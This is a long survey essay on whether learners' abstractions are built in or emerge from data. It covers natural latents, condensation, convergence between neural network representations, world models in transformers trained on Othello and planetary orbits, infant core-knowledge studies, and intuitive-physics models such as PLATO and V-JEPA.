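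We can't tell from human agreement whether shared abstractions are built in or learned from experience. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that groups on different continents, with different languages and customs, form similar concepts. But these groups have the same kind of eyes and brains, so the similarities may come from evolution. Theorems about arbitrary learners avoid this problem, and experiments on networks that learn from different kinds of data partly avoid it.

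### Two hundred thermometers

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, asked when one learner can be certain that its concepts translate into another's. Their two learners, Alice and Bob, give the same probabilities to two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂. They explain the observations with different latent variables, which are quantities that a model uses but nobody observes directly. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

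- Mediation: for someone who knows the variable, X₁ contains no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out the variable, and so is X₂ alone.

Suppose a thermostat keeps a room at one of 16 settings, spaced one degree apart. Two hundred thermometers hang in the room, each with its own random error of about a degree. Let X₁ be the readings of one hundred of them and X₂ the readings of the rest. If we know the setting, we can learn nothing more about X₂ from X₁, so the setting meets the mediation condition. A single reading, rounded to the nearest degree, gives the right setting only 38 percent of the time. But if we average any hundred readings, the chance of being off by more than half a degree is less than one in a million, so the setting also meets the redundancy condition almost perfectly.

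Bob may never have thought about settings, and his model may instead describe how fast the air molecules move. The theorem guarantees that his latent variable still determines the setting if it meets the mediation condition. To see why, suppose that some value of Bob's variable were consistent with a setting of either 20 or 21 degrees. If the first hundred readings then averaged 20, he could infer that the others would also average about 20. The two halves would still contain information about each other, which mediation rules out.

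Natural latents are also the only concepts with this guarantee. Bob could choose the first hundred readings as his latent variable, since once X₁ is known, it gives no further information about X₂. He could also choose the second hundred. If Alice wants a concept that translates whatever Bob chooses, it must satisfy the redundancy condition, which means she can compute it from either half alone.

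The theorem tolerates small errors. Suppose Bob's variable leaves at most ε bits of information shared between the halves, and each half leaves at most δ bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable. Then Bob's variable leaves at most ε + 2δ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Alice's concept is whether the first batch came up mostly heads. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that, so knowing only the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

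### What the translation theorem leaves open

If Bob stores a hundred raw readings without averaging them, he has all the information about the setting but hasn't yet extracted it. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that Bob has the concept in a form he can use.

Natural latents also don't always exist. Two single thermometers give related readings because both depend on the setting, but neither reading determines it, so no variable meets both conditions exactly. The problem remains with two hundred thermometers if the temperature can take any value. Either half of the readings nearly always determines the temperature to the nearest degree, but given that rounded temperature, the halves still share information about tenths of a degree. If Alice rounds more finely, they share less, but the rounded value becomes harder to recover from one half. Wentworth and Lorell expect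 most interesting natural latents to be approximate.

As the thermometer example shows, whether there is a natural latent depends on how we group the observations. Alice and Bob have to agree on this grouping before the theorem applies. A robot might group its observations by camera region or by time, so its grouping would depend on its sensors and clock.

The theorem doesn't show that learners will use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell offer two reasons to expect that they will. Any variable that explains what the halves have in common must contain at least the information in the natural latent, so a learner with little memory has a reason to store just that. The natural latent also contains everything that both halves reveal independently, which helps a learner that can't rely on any one input. These reasons are plausible, and the first fits well with compression, but they are intuitions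 rather than proofs.

Finally, Alice and Bob must already make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about everything else. Learners that can run on a real computer are not guaranteed to reach this agreement.

### Filing information by what it is about

A natural latent is a single shared variable, but a learner needs many concepts, some broader than others. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, deals with systems of concepts. It also addresses a weakness of compression. Demski (2025) observes in *Condensation* that the shortest program for some data can be an incomprehensible mess, because nothing in the mathematics requires it to keep different things separate.

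Condensation assumes that someone will ask about parts of the data. The learner stores information in pieces and labels each piece with the parts it is about. The pieces labeled with a part must together be enough to reconstruct it. A narrow piece can be shorter if it builds on broader ones. To answer a question about some parts, the learner reads every piece labeled with any of them. The number of bits it reads can't be lower than the entropy of those parts, which is the smallest average number of bits that could record them. A condensation is perfect if it reaches this minimum for every possible question.

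Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, gives a small example. A coin toss picks a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. The data contain four bits, one for the topic and one for each choice of word. We can compare three ways of filing them:

| How the learner files the data | Cost of asking about one word | About two words | About all three |
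|---|---|---|---|
| Each word separately | 2 bits | 4 bits | 6 bits |
| Everything in one piece | 4 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| The topic in a shared piece, each choice separately | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits |

A learner that minimizes only total length has no reason to prefer the last row to the one above it. But only the last row has the shortest possible length for every question, and in that row "topic" is a separate concept.

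Eisenstat's main result is that learners who condense the same data well end up with corresponding concepts. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, explain the case where both condensations are perfect. For any set of parts of the data, all the pieces in one condensation whose labels include the whole set together determine those in the other, and vice versa. For the set of words 1 and 2, for example, both learners must have something equivalent to the topic. Gillen and Chiang also show that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this. When the condensations are imperfect, some information can end up in neighbouring concepts, and the theorem limits the resulting uncertainty.

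Perfect condensation is demanding, because any one part must determine every piece that involves it. This condition holds here because a single word reveals the topic. Demski notes that some data don't allow even an approximately perfect condensation, and that the theory ignores how much computation is needed. That omission matters a great deal for concepts like the glider.

Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, describes a case where he doesn't expect concepts to match one to one. Suppose a point repeatedly moves one step left or right at random, and two learners summarise its path by recording its position at certain moments. If they choose different moments, their variables differ, but a few of one learner's variables are enough to estimate each of the other's. He also says the theory needs examples that are less artificial. Kirchner calculated condensation scores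 for features of real language models, but didn't test whether two good representations agree.

### Do trained networks agree?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, whatever kind of data they learn from. To test this, they compared vision networks with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. A vision network turns each image into a list of numbers, and a language model does the same for each caption. These numbers are used to find the ten images most similar to each image and the ten captions most similar to its caption. The neighbour overlap is the fraction of those ten images whose own captions are among the ten captions. Unrelated networks would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models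 had a higher overlap with vision networks.

The overlap is far from complete. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured an overlap of 0.135 between the vision network DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, so on average between one and two of the ten neighbours matched.

Some of the evidence for convergence came from flawed measurements. One popular measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all items at once and ranges from 0 to 1. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that CKA can be high for unrelated networks if the lists of numbers they use to represent each item are long compared with the number of test items. Deeper networks also tend to score higher, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both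 problems by shuffling the items many times and counting only the similarity above what shuffled data produced. Across 204 pairs of networks, the correction reduced the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

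*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues from such results that supporters of the Platonic hypothesis risk mistaking spurious correlation for genuine representation. This criticism is fair for the CKA results, but chance can't easily explain neighbour overlap that stays above the level found in shuffled data.

Researchers still disagree about how far the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) linked all the items in each network into a tree with the smallest total length. The share of links that two networks had in common also grew with capability. But the score fell to 35 percent of its original value when they weighted shared links by how closely their lengths matched, giving full weight only to links of equal length and about 37 percent to those that differed by a tenth.

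In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that about 88 percent of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the trees add little evidence of agreement at larger scales. They also found that the correction by Gröger and colleagues can remove a trend when applied to the best match among layers. At fixed layers, the trend in CKA with language-model size kept its direction after correction. Whether networks converge on the overall arrangement of things is therefore still open.

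Different learners don't agree on fine details. When Koepke and colleagues searched for neighbours among 15 million items instead of 1,024, the overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, the nearest neighbours of a car may be other cars. In a large one, the vision network finds cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions that name the same model of car. The overlap stays stable if the number of neighbours grows with the collection, so Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to the change of scale. Both findings fit the view that the networks share broad categories but organise each category differently.

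This is roughly what the theory of natural latents predicts. An image of a car and its caption both show that there is a car, but few captions include the car's pose. We can't expect learners to converge on information that only one of them receives.

### Shared data or a shared world?

Networks might also agree because they learned from the same data. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* by training pairs of networks on datasets with a controlled amount of overlap. They also varied how much the tasks overlapped while keeping the data fixed. For example, two networks saw identical images of coloured shapes and digits, but one had to name the shape and the other the digit. Sharing data or tasks generally made networks more similar, and sharing both had the strongest effect.

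Many large language models learn from the same websites, so their agreement is weak evidence about what they would learn from the world alone. The overlap between DINOv2, an image model, and OpenLLaMA, a language model, is better evidence because DINOv2 learned from images without labels. It suggests that a learner can arrive at some of the categories people use without anyone naming them. But people chose what to photograph, and OpenLLaMA learned its categories from human writing.

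Shared architecture could also explain some of the agreement. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models on up to 800 reasoning problems. Untrained models with random parameters had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with only 0.612 for trained models. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from architecture rather than learning. Some of the similarity may instead be the artefact that Gröger and colleagues found, since these models represent each problem with thousands of numbers. Either way, a high CKA between two language models doesn't show that they learned the same concepts. Architecture is a less convincing explanation for the overlap between images and captions, because there is no evident reason why an untrained network would represent pixels and text alike.

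Usama and Chang also found that the trained models agreed much more in the layers before they settled on an answer (0.875) than in the later ones (0.274). Their internal states were more alike on problems most models got wrong (0.897) than on problems most got right (0.830), although the pattern was reversed for mathematics. If the similarity came mainly from an accurate shared picture of the world, we would expect the models to be more alike on the problems most of them got right.

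Most of these networks learned from text or images without acting on anything. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), convergence between networks that predict the effects of actions is largely unexplored.

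## Do trained neural networks recover the variables behind their data?

Agreement between networks is only indirect evidence about where abstractions come from, because shared data or architecture can also produce it. For a more direct test, researchers generate data from known hidden variables, train a network on the data alone, and look for those variables inside it.

Most of these networks learn to predict the next symbol in a sequence. Their prediction loss is a code length, so training is in effect a search for a shorter code. Nobody supplies the variables, so if a trained network represents them, they emerged during training. But the loss measures only the bits needed to encode the data. It omits the bits needed to describe the model, which a two-part code would include, so a short law and a clumsy method that predict equally well have the same loss.

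### A board game without a board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) set up an early test with the game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. The network was a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It received each game as a list of squares, each treated as a word from a 60-word vocabulary. It never received a board, colours or rules, and nothing indicated that square C4 is next to B4.

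A network that gives each of the 60 playable squares in Othello the same probability needs 5.9 bits per move. If it divides the probability equally among ten legal moves, it needs only about 3.3. Which moves are legal depends on the colours of the discs, so keeping track of the board reduces the number of bits needed. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorised games can't explain this result, because another network, whose training data lacked one of the four possible opening moves, was wrong only 0.02 percent of the time on games outside its training data.

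Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the network's internal numbers whether each square was black, white or empty. Their best probe, a small neural network, misclassified 1.7 percent of the squares. The same kind of probe misclassified 26 percent when applied to an untrained network.

### Reading a variable and changing it

A successful probe proves little by itself, because the variable may be predictable from the input alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) therefore compares probe scores with a floor, the score that simple features of the input reach without the network. An earlier study read the locations of places in New York City from the language model Llama-2 with an R² of up to 0.36. Garg reached 0.33 using only letter combinations in the places' names. For places around the world, the probes clearly did better than predictions from names. A powerful probe may also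 compute the variable on its own instead of reading it from the network, and a network may contain a variable that it never uses.

Researchers test whether a network uses a variable by changing that variable inside the network and watching the output. Li and colleagues picked a disc and adjusted the network's internal numbers until the probe reported the opposite colour. Later layers partly undid the change, so the researchers repeated it layer by layer. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board instead of the real one, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) notes that some of the altered boards can't arise in ordinary play, so the network can't have memorised what follows them.

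Linear probes had failed at first, with error rates of at least 20 percent. That is no better than Garg's baseline, which records who placed each disc and ignores later colour changes. Neel Nanda and colleagues explained why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The network encodes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. With these labels, a linear probe is right about 99 percent of the time, against a baseline of 81 percent.

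Compression is a plausible explanation. Representing pieces as "mine" and "yours" requires only one rule for legal moves, whereas representing them as black and white requires a separate copy of the rule for each player. The researchers had looked for black and white, the variable they would have used, but the network had formed one that suits the task better.

Networks don't always use the board state that a probe can read from them, though. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports only a weak causal link between board probes and predicted moves. The changes to the network's internal numbers that most affected the probe were almost unrelated to those that most affected the next move. Whether a network uses the board state therefore has to be tested separately for each network.

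### Keeping track of uncertainty

In Othello, the list of moves determines the board. More often, a learner can only estimate the hidden state. Suppose a machine endlessly prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and we start watching at an unknown point in the cycle:

| Digits seen so far | What comes next in the cycle | Chance that the next digit is 1 | Chance that the one after is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
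| none | any of the three, equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | certainly the random digit | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, equally likely | 1/2 | 3/4 |

A learner's belief state is the set of probabilities it gives to the hidden states. All three belief states in the table give the same prediction for the next digit but different predictions for the digit after that. With three hidden states, we can draw each belief state as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one hidden state.

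Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, predicted that transformers would represent these points despite being trained only to predict the next symbol. For one process with three hidden states, the points form a fractal. Using a linear probe, the researchers found the same fractal in the network's 64 internal numbers, and it became sharper during training. When they matched the internal numbers with the wrong belief states, the probe put every point at the centre of the triangle.

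Another process printed two random digits followed by a third that depends on both. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. Distances between the network's internal states matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, but matched distances between next-digit predictions with an R² of only 0.31. So the network had kept distinctions it didn't need for predicting the next digit, although the researchers had to combine all its layers to find them.

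These processes had only one hidden part. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), five hidden processes ran side by side, and each combination of their outputs became one of 432 symbols. Nothing in a symbol indicated that it combined five outputs. A network that tracked all combinations of hidden states would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while one that tracked each process separately would need only 5 × 2 = 10. During training, the network's activity shrank to about 10 dimensions, with a separate set of dimensions for each process.

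When the researchers linked the processes so that tracking them separately lost information, the networks still started by representing them separately and added dimensions only later. This preference for separate parts is an inductive bias, since it appeared even where the data counted against it. But the bias doesn't specify what the parts are, which the networks learned from data. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends this work to agents that influence one another.

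### Belief states in language models

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for belief states in six open-weight language models, including Qwen3.5-9B. They gave each model 20,000 letters generated by a hidden process without changing the model's parameters, so it had to work out the process from the prompt. They used 40 processes, including 30 they designed for the study. The models' predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters. After 15,000 letters, linear probes recovered the belief states with peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

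The researchers also replaced the belief state at the last ten letters with a different one. The models' predictions then fit the new belief state better than the original. This is the strongest evidence so far that the result extends beyond small networks trained for the purpose, but it has weaknesses. The researchers had selected processes that the models predict well. Their probes also scored surprisingly high on sequences in which each letter depended on at most the one before. And since a belief state includes a prediction for the next letter, the replacement may have changed the models' predictions through that part alone.

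The models also made limited use of the information they contained. For most processes, Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as well as a method based only on the last three to five letters.

The hidden states behind ordinary text are much harder to find because nobody knows them in advance. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) identifies 13 candidates in the language model Gemma-2-9B and calls the evidence preliminary.

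### Planets without gravity

The best-known evidence against emergence comes from astronomy. In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them with a force that also applies to other problems:

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. To find out whether it had learned anything like Newton's mechanics, they tested how it generalised to new tasks.

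Their method, the inductive bias probe, is easiest to follow for a counter that moves along a line of five squares, starting on the first. The network has learned to predict sequences of the moves "left", "right" and "stay". Both "right, right, left" and "right" end on the second square, so a learner that thinks in terms of position should treat these sequences alike. The probe checks this in five steps:

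1. Choose a variable to test for, here the position of the counter.
2. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and label 100 sequences by the position they end on.
3. Train a copy of the network a little further on these examples, which researchers call fine-tuning, and have it label new sequences.
4. Repeat this with new random labels, for a total of 100 fine-tuned copies.
5. Measure how consistently sequences with the same final position get the same label, and how well the labels distinguish different positions.

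On both measures, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, although its top prediction was always a legal move. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a running memory, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

In Othello, a transformer trained on games scored 0.70 and 0.62, while an untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84. By these measures, training on games had not taught the network to generalise by board. It gave more similar labels to different boards if they allowed the same next moves, the distinction its training rewarded most directly. But training did help with other new tasks, so something about the board had carried over. The trained transformer correctly identified which colour had more discs 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the untrained one.

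For the orbits, the variable consisted of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the labels were numbers calculated from these. The network often made different predictions for similar states and similar predictions for different ones. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of gravity and used software to search for a formula that fit its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, including cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), and none was Newton's. When they gave a simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure found Newton's law all five times.

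### Did fine-tuning destroy the evidence?

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and argued that fine-tuning had damaged what it was supposed to measure. With the network's parameters frozen, a linear probe predicted the force with a correlation of 0.91 in solar systems outside the training range. After full fine-tuning, the network's own predictions had a correlation of only 0.05. Fine-tuning had weakened the network's internal record of speed and distance. Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass.

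This objection is persuasive for the test on our own solar system, which has only one star. It is less persuasive for the five wrong formulas, because Vafa and colleagues say the fine-tuning for those used thousands of systems with different stars.

The high correlation also doesn't show that the network uses force to predict orbits. A linear probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, but this is a weak baseline because force depends nonlinearly on distance. A network that transforms positions in many nonlinear ways could make force easier for a linear probe to read without computing it for any purpose.

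The two results are compatible, because the network may contain enough information to reconstruct the force without being able to use it as a concept in new tasks.

### When Newton's law appears

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated which design choices had kept the force from appearing. One problem was that Vafa and colleagues had turned positions into symbols by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins. Each bin was represented by numbers that were random at the start of training, so neighbouring bins were as unrelated as distant ones, and the network had to learn the layout of space from scratch. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned only a rough map (R² = 0.86), which made distances hard to calculate.

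Fewer bins or more data improve the map. In a simpler task with V bins and D training symbols, the error followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. The network can instead be given the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then build up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away, but Liu and colleagues mostly prevented this by adding noise to the past positions during training. With the right amount of noise, these networks predicted orbits better than the best networks with bins.

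They still didn't learn Newton's law. That depended on how many past positions the network could use:

| Past positions available | R² for the shape of the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

A network with 100 positions can fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler would have done. With two positions, it can use a standard approximation to Newton's laws:

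next position ≈ 2 · current position − previous position + acceleration · (time step)².

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line. If a planet's coordinate went from 1.00 to 1.10, they give 1.20. The last term corrects this for gravity, so the network needs something equivalent to the force.

The ellipse is still an abstraction, a compact description that nobody gave to the network, and networks with the longer memory predicted orbits more accurately. As with the bouncing light, whose path was short enough to list, a more general law would have helped little, because these data contained only single planets circling a fixed star. Newton's law has a greater advantage when one rule has to cover many kinds of motion.

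Liu and colleagues also tested only the case in which every star has the same pull, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. If stars differed, the network would need at least three positions, because two are not enough to work out how strongly a star pulls. The limit of two positions contains no concept of force, but the researchers chose it because they knew the form of Newton's law.

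### What the successful cases have in common

The variables appeared most clearly when the network needed them to predict its training data and had no equally good substitute. A network can't reliably predict legal Othello moves without information about the colours of the discs, but it can predict an elliptical orbit without calculating a force. How the inputs are encoded also matters, because a network that first has to learn which positions are close to each other needs more data before it can learn anything based on distance.

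How far ahead a network is trained to predict may also matter. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) discusses networks trained on routes through a city. They predicted the next step almost perfectly but often failed to encode the overall street layout, and small disturbances led them to produce impossible routes. Training a network to predict several steps at once is a promising remedy, though it can introduce new errors, such as impossible intermediate steps on the way to a correct destination.

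A designer can influence which variable appears without naming it, as with the choice of a robot's motors, and may do so by accident, as with the 7,000 bins.

### Tests on recent frontier models

Outside researchers generally can't examine the internal numbers of the strongest commercial models, so they test how the models behave. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a model designs experiments in a simulated world and then must state that world's laws. Allowed 16 rounds of experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 found that gravity in one world weakened with distance r in proportion to 1/r instead of 1/r². This was a real discovery about that world but hardly a new concept, since the model described the law as the two-dimensional counterpart of Newton's, which it could have known from its training text.

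Models can also fall back on familiar physics when given different rules. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the rules of invented worlds. In the hardest world, the models got the direction of change right in all 60 numerical predictions, but in 23 of them the size of the change followed from ordinary physics instead of the stated rules. In a simpler world where force equals mass times velocity, this never happened in 45 predictions. Newer models have replaced all three, so the error rates may be out of date.

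*World Agent* (2026) tested eight models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, on keeping a simulated world running. The best models scored 0.56 to 0.72 out of 1 when given the rules in machine-readable form, and no model scored above 0.15 without them. Step-by-step feedback raised the scores to between 0.16 and 0.53, but the models still couldn't reliably predict the world's state 48 time units ahead.

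## How much built-in knowledge do infants and sample-efficient machines use?

The networks that learned Othello and planetary orbits each trained on millions of examples. Infants learn how objects behave from far less experience, possibly because they start with some knowledge of objects, space and number. If so, a machine may need similar built-in knowledge to learn as quickly.

### What infants expect of objects

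The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke is the best-known defender of this explanation. Her *Précis of What Babies Know* (2024) describes six systems of "core knowledge", for places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. She argues that these systems work from birth, without conscious thought, and that humans share them with distantly related animals. The object system represents things as solid bodies that move along continuous paths and still exist when out of sight.

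Infants can't tell us what they expect, so researchers measure how long they look at events. In a violation-of-expectation experiment, infants see a possible event and a similar impossible one. If they look longer at the impossible event, researchers infer that it surprised them. At 2.5 months, for example, infants look longer when an object disappears behind one screen and comes out from behind another without appearing in the gap between them.

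In one of Spelke's experiments, four-month-olds saw a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block. When they lost interest, the researchers removed the block to reveal either a whole rod or two short pieces. If the rod's visible ends had moved back and forth together, the infants looked longer at the two pieces, which suggests that they expected a single rod. If the rod had stayed still, they looked equally long at both.

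Infants' built-in knowledge is quite limited. In an experiment by Fei Xu and Susan Carey, a toy duck and a shoe appeared alternately from behind a screen. Ten-month-olds weren't surprised when the screen was removed to reveal only one object. They had noticed that the duck and the shoe looked different, but they didn't use this difference to count the objects.

Some psychologists think Spelke reads too much into looking times. In *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, Spelke (2024) replies that studies of infants' reaching and experiments with animals agree with the findings about objects. Some caution is still warranted, because a well-known finding about social evaluation, that infants prefer characters who help others, has failed to replicate. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) reports that after several failed replications, 37 laboratories repeated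 the study with a standard protocol and found no such preference. This doesn't count much against core knowledge, since Spelke suspects that infants learn to make moral evaluations.

### Animals raised without the relevant experience

Infants have been looking at objects for months by the time they can take part in most experiments. Researchers can control an animal's experience from birth, so animal studies are a better test of what is built in.

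In the 1950s, Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk placed animals on a platform between a shallow drop and a deep one, with a sheet of glass making both sides safe to walk on. Rats raised in the dark avoided the deep side the first time they were in the light. Cats raised in the dark walked on both sides at first, but began to avoid the deep side within days as their vision improved. The cats can't have learned this from falling, because the glass had always held them.

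In 2024, Justin Wood, Spelke and colleagues tested object permanence by raising newborn chicks in virtual worlds where the only objects were on screens. Some chicks saw objects that teleported whenever the objects were out of view. After thousands of such events and no normal ones, these chicks still searched for hidden objects as if objects moved continuously.

This is strong evidence that chicks have the abstraction before they have any data that could teach it, but not that everything they can do with objects is built in. In 2023, Wood's group trained neural networks on simulated views from a chick's chamber, and the networks learned to recognise an object from new angles, as chicks do. So a general learner can acquire at least that skill from a newborn chick's experience.

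Even an innate ability may involve a kind of learning. Before mice open their eyes, cells in their retinas produce patterns of activity that resemble what an animal sees when it moves forward. Spelke suggests that brains might similarly simulate moving solid objects before birth. If she is right, the brain trains itself on data it generates. But whatever generates realistic collisions in that simulation already contains some information about objects.

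### Three views of what a machine should start with

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake and colleagues argued that machines need something like the "start-up software" of young children, including intuitive physics and psychology. They noted that DeepMind's Atari network practised each game for about 924 hours, while the human player it was compared with practised for about two. But people come to a new game with years of experience of objects, so this comparison provides little evidence about what is innate.

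In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill almost without limit by adding built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. Comparing learners that start with different amounts of knowledge therefore requires stating what each one knew beforehand.

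Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wants to build in as little as possible. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) quotes him as wanting an agent that "contains nothing specific to the world". He argues that building in human knowledge helps at first but later holds progress back, as it did in computer chess and vision. He also argues that the world is too large for designers to anticipate everything an agent will need.

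His proposed architecture, OaK, would create abstractions while the agent is running. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) lists five steps, which might look like this for our robot:

1. Construct a feature from existing ones, such as "the ball is touching the wall".
2. Make it a subtask to bring that about.
3. Learn a way of acting, called an option, that does so.
4. Learn a model of what happens when the robot uses the option.
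5. Plan with that model.

Successful features then become the material for more abstract ones. This would be a strong form of emergence, but nobody has shown it working on a large scale. According to The Tech, Sutton acknowledges this and says networks still can't reliably keep learning without forgetting or losing their ability to learn.

In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton also conceded that when today's networks generalise well, it is because researchers tried different representations until they found one that worked. He wants algorithms to find good representations instead. He often cites animals as his model of learning from experience, but newborn animals also provide some of the best evidence for built-in knowledge.

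### PLATO: physics with the objects supplied

Two experiments on intuitive physics are often cited on opposite sides of the debate over built-in knowledge. Both adapt the looking-time method by using a network's prediction error as a measure of surprise. A network passes if its error is larger for an impossible video than for a matching possible one, so guessing scores 50 percent.

*Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022) describes a network called PLATO. The dataset supplied an outline of every object and indicated which outlines belonged to the same object from frame to frame. PLATO compressed each object into 16 numbers and learned to predict how those numbers would change as objects interacted. A comparison network represented the whole scene with a single list of 128 numbers, the same total as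 PLATO's eight object slots.

| What the videos test | PLATO | Without separate objects |
|---|---|---|
| Objects move along continuous paths | 89% | 71% |
| Objects change direction only as inertia allows | 73% | 69% |
| Objects persist when hidden | 68% | 51% |
| Solid objects don't pass through each other | 72% | 50% |
| Properties such as shape stay the same | 66% | 49% |

PLATO had to learn the physics, because it showed no effect before training. It still performed well when Piloto and colleagues trained the part that predicts motion on only 50,000 clips, which they equate with 28 hours of viewing. (That assumes two seconds per clip. Their figure of 52 days for the full set of 300,000 assumes 15 seconds, which would make 50,000 clips about 208 hours.)

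These results show that knowing where the objects are can be a great advantage, but not that a learner must be given this information. In preliminary tests, the gap between the two kinds of network was considerably smaller when the training videos were more like the test videos. Piloto and colleagues suggest that dividing scenes into objects mainly helps a network generalise to events unlike those it has seen.

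### V-JEPA: physics without supplied objects

The second experiment used V-JEPA, a network from Meta that learns by predicting missing parts of videos. One part of the network encodes what is visible, and another predicts how the hidden parts would be encoded. Since the network doesn't have to reproduce every pixel, it can ignore unpredictable details such as the texture of a carpet.

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) reports that V-JEPA, a video model with no built-in concept of objects, scored 98 percent on IntPhys, a test of object permanence, continuity and constant shape. It scored 66 and 62 percent on two other tests. A version trained on 128 hours of unique video still scored over 70 percent on each property in IntPhys, although training repeated each video about 2,000 times.

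Garrido and colleagues conclude that core knowledge needn't be hardwired. For object permanence, this is good evidence. But on solidity and collisions, the network they analysed in detail did no better than untrained ones. It also had a good deal built in:

- It received video in patches of 16 by 16 pixels and two frames, with codes for each patch's height, width and time. It therefore didn't have to discover the layout of space or the order of events.
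- The researchers trained it on mirrored, cropped and stretched clips, which encourages it to treat left and right alike and to tolerate changes in size.
- People had filmed the videos and generally pointed the camera at something worth watching. Training only on short clips of hand movements left the network close to chance.
- At test time, the researchers chose how many past frames the network could use for each property, picking the number that gave the best score. A fixed number lowered the scores somewhat.

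None of these amounts to the concept "object", but together they make it easier to learn.

The success also depends on the test. IntPhys 2 has more realistic scenes and moving cameras, and people score 96 percent on it. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 52 percent for a later V-JEPA trained on more than a million hours of video and 54 percent for one trained on 128 hours, so more video of this kind evidently didn't help.

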